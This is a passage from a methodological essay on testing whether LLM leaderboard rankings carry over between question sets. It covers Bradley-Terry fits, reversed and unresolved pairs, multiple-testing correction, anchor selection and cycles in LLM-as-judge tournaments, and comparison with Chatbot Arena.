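The Bradley-Terry model can also miss changes that don't fit a single strength per candidate. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) presents a test of whether each pair has the same win probability in two sets of comparisons, with almost no assumptions about those probabilities. In one application, it detected a difference between preferences that people stated directly and preferences inferred from their numerical scores. The test usually has less power than one based on Bradley-Terry, because ten candidates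 have 45 win rates but only nine independent differences between their shifts in strength.

### Pairs that keep their order, reverse or stay unresolved

A buyer usually wants to know how two particular models compare. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models *resolved* if the confidence interval for the difference in their strengths lies entirely above or below zero. With one interval from each question set, a pair keeps its order if both intervals lie on the same side of zero, reverses if they lie on opposite sides, and is unresolved if either contains zero.

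Suppose that ten candidates give this result:

| | Pairs | Same order in the estimates | Opposite order in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved on both sets | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Unresolved | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Kendall's tau, which counts all seven disagreements between the two rankings, is 0.69. Only two of the disagreements are established reversals, and those two may be what matters to someone choosing between the models involved. The other five could disappear with another sample of questions.

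Unresolved pairs are common even in published rankings. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found too few questions to reliably resolve four of the nine pairs of adjacent models. Six pairs were unresolved after allowing for the relation between questions on the same subject.

With 45 pairs, some will appear resolved by chance. *PerfArena* compares its 78 pairs of models by refitting the Bradley-Terry scores to 10,000 resamples of the data and applying Holm's correction. For 45 tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, until one exceeds its threshold. In a transfer check, the evaluator should resample whole questions rather than single debates. To call a pair reversed, the evaluator needs a significant result on each set, in opposite directions, so the larger of the two p-values goes into the correction.

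*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same requirement to languages instead of question sources. It reports that 7 of 15 pairs of models reverse their order between languages, and that all seven reversals are significant after correction for 15 tests. But for each pair, the paper tests the two of eight languages that disagree most. The correction doesn't account for that choice, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. A transfer check with two fixed question sets avoids this problem.

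The same comparisons also give a range of possible ranks for each candidate. If two of the other nine clearly beat a candidate and it clearly beats five, its rank is between third and fifth. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes such ranges for leaderboards, with corrections that make all of them hold at once. Publishing these ranges for both sets helps readers see which apparent changes in rank could be noise.

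### Opponents, cycles and pairings

A ranking can also change because the candidates faced different opponents. Some evaluators save money by comparing every candidate with a single *anchor*. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried each of 22 models as the anchor on 750 Arena-Hard prompts, without debate, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest.

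The strongest model is a poor anchor because prompts on which it beats every other model give no information about how the others compare. With o3 as the anchor, this happened on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55–45 split between two models takes 617 prompts on which they get different verdicts. Getting that many with o3 as the anchor would take about 1,370 prompts in total, nearly twice the size of the benchmark.

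In a transfer check, the same anchor could be informative on one question set and nearly useless on the other. If the synthetic questions are so hard that only the anchor handles them well, almost every candidate loses to it, and the ranking on that set is mostly noise. The two rankings would then agree poorly even if the candidates' relative strengths had not changed.

Anchors cause another problem when preferences form a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles and other contradictions in single-answer comparisons. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they found contradictions on 4% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength and on 8% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the figure was 21% to 23% in every group. Most of these contradictions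 averaged out across all the prompts, and the 20 models formed no cycles as long as GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, though the ranking still depended on the anchor.

Cycles among whole models also seem to be rare in debates, judging by the single marginal case in Cao and Zhao's tournament. But even one cycle can make win rates seem not to carry over if the two question sets use different pairings. Suppose that on both synthetic and real questions, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of debates. If the tournament on synthetic questions includes only A–B and B–C, the ranking is A, B, C. If the tournament on real questions includes only B–C and C–A, the ranking is B, C, A, so A falls from first to last even though no win rate has changed.

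Tournaments that pair only neighbours create this risk, because their pairings depend on earlier results. Auto-Arena uses a Swiss-style tournament in which each of the nine models meets four others of similar rank, so about half of the 36 possible pairings take place. When Zhao and colleagues added Llama-3-70B, it beat Qwen1.5-72B in its first pairing and jumped above GPT-4. It then lost to GPT-4 and settled in second place after facing two more opponents. On another question set, an early result could go the other way and lead to different opponents.

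Xu and colleagues recommend having every model meet every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Doing so raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% with a fixed anchor to 96.4%. They also propose a Swiss-style method that needs fewer comparisons and works almost as well for adding models to an existing leaderboard. For a transfer check with about ten candidates, running every pairing is worthwhile. If there are too many candidates for that, the evaluator should choose a list of pairings in advance and use it on both question sets.

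The scoring method can also change the ranking. Traditional Elo ratings update after every result, so they depend on the order of the debates. If models A and B both start at 1500 points and each wins one of their two debates, a common version of Elo leaves A at 1498.5 if it won the first and at 1501.5 if it won the second. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting all the results at once, as the Bradley-Terry method does, removes this dependence.

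### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Zhao and colleagues cite their high correlations with Chatbot Arena as further evidence that synthetic questions are a good substitute for real ones. The prompts on Chatbot Arena are closer to user questions than the 30 mathematics problems. But the judges and format also differ, because people on Chatbot Arena vote on replies from models that never respond to each other.

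*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* reports that changing only the judge on Arena-Hard lowers Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and drops it from second place to eighth. If the synthetic questions inflated a model's score and the LLM judges lowered it by a similar amount, its rank could match the one on Chatbot Arena even though neither the questions nor the judges were good substitutes for Chatbot Arena's. A low correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from the questions, the judges or the debates.

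The correlation of 0.92 across fifteen models is still some evidence that rankings carry over, since it would be very unlikely if synthetic questions had completely scrambled the models' order. But the models ranged from Llama 2 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and almost any reasonable test would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead. The correlation is therefore little evidence that rankings carry over for models close enough that a buyer would hesitate between them.

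Auto-Arena's Chinese-language tournament gives similar support, but from fewer models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.9286 with Chatbot Arena's Chinese-language leaderboard for the seven models in both (95% interval about 0.58 to 0.99). If there were no ties, the rankings differed only in the order of two pairs of neighbouring models. The questions, judges and format again all changed together.
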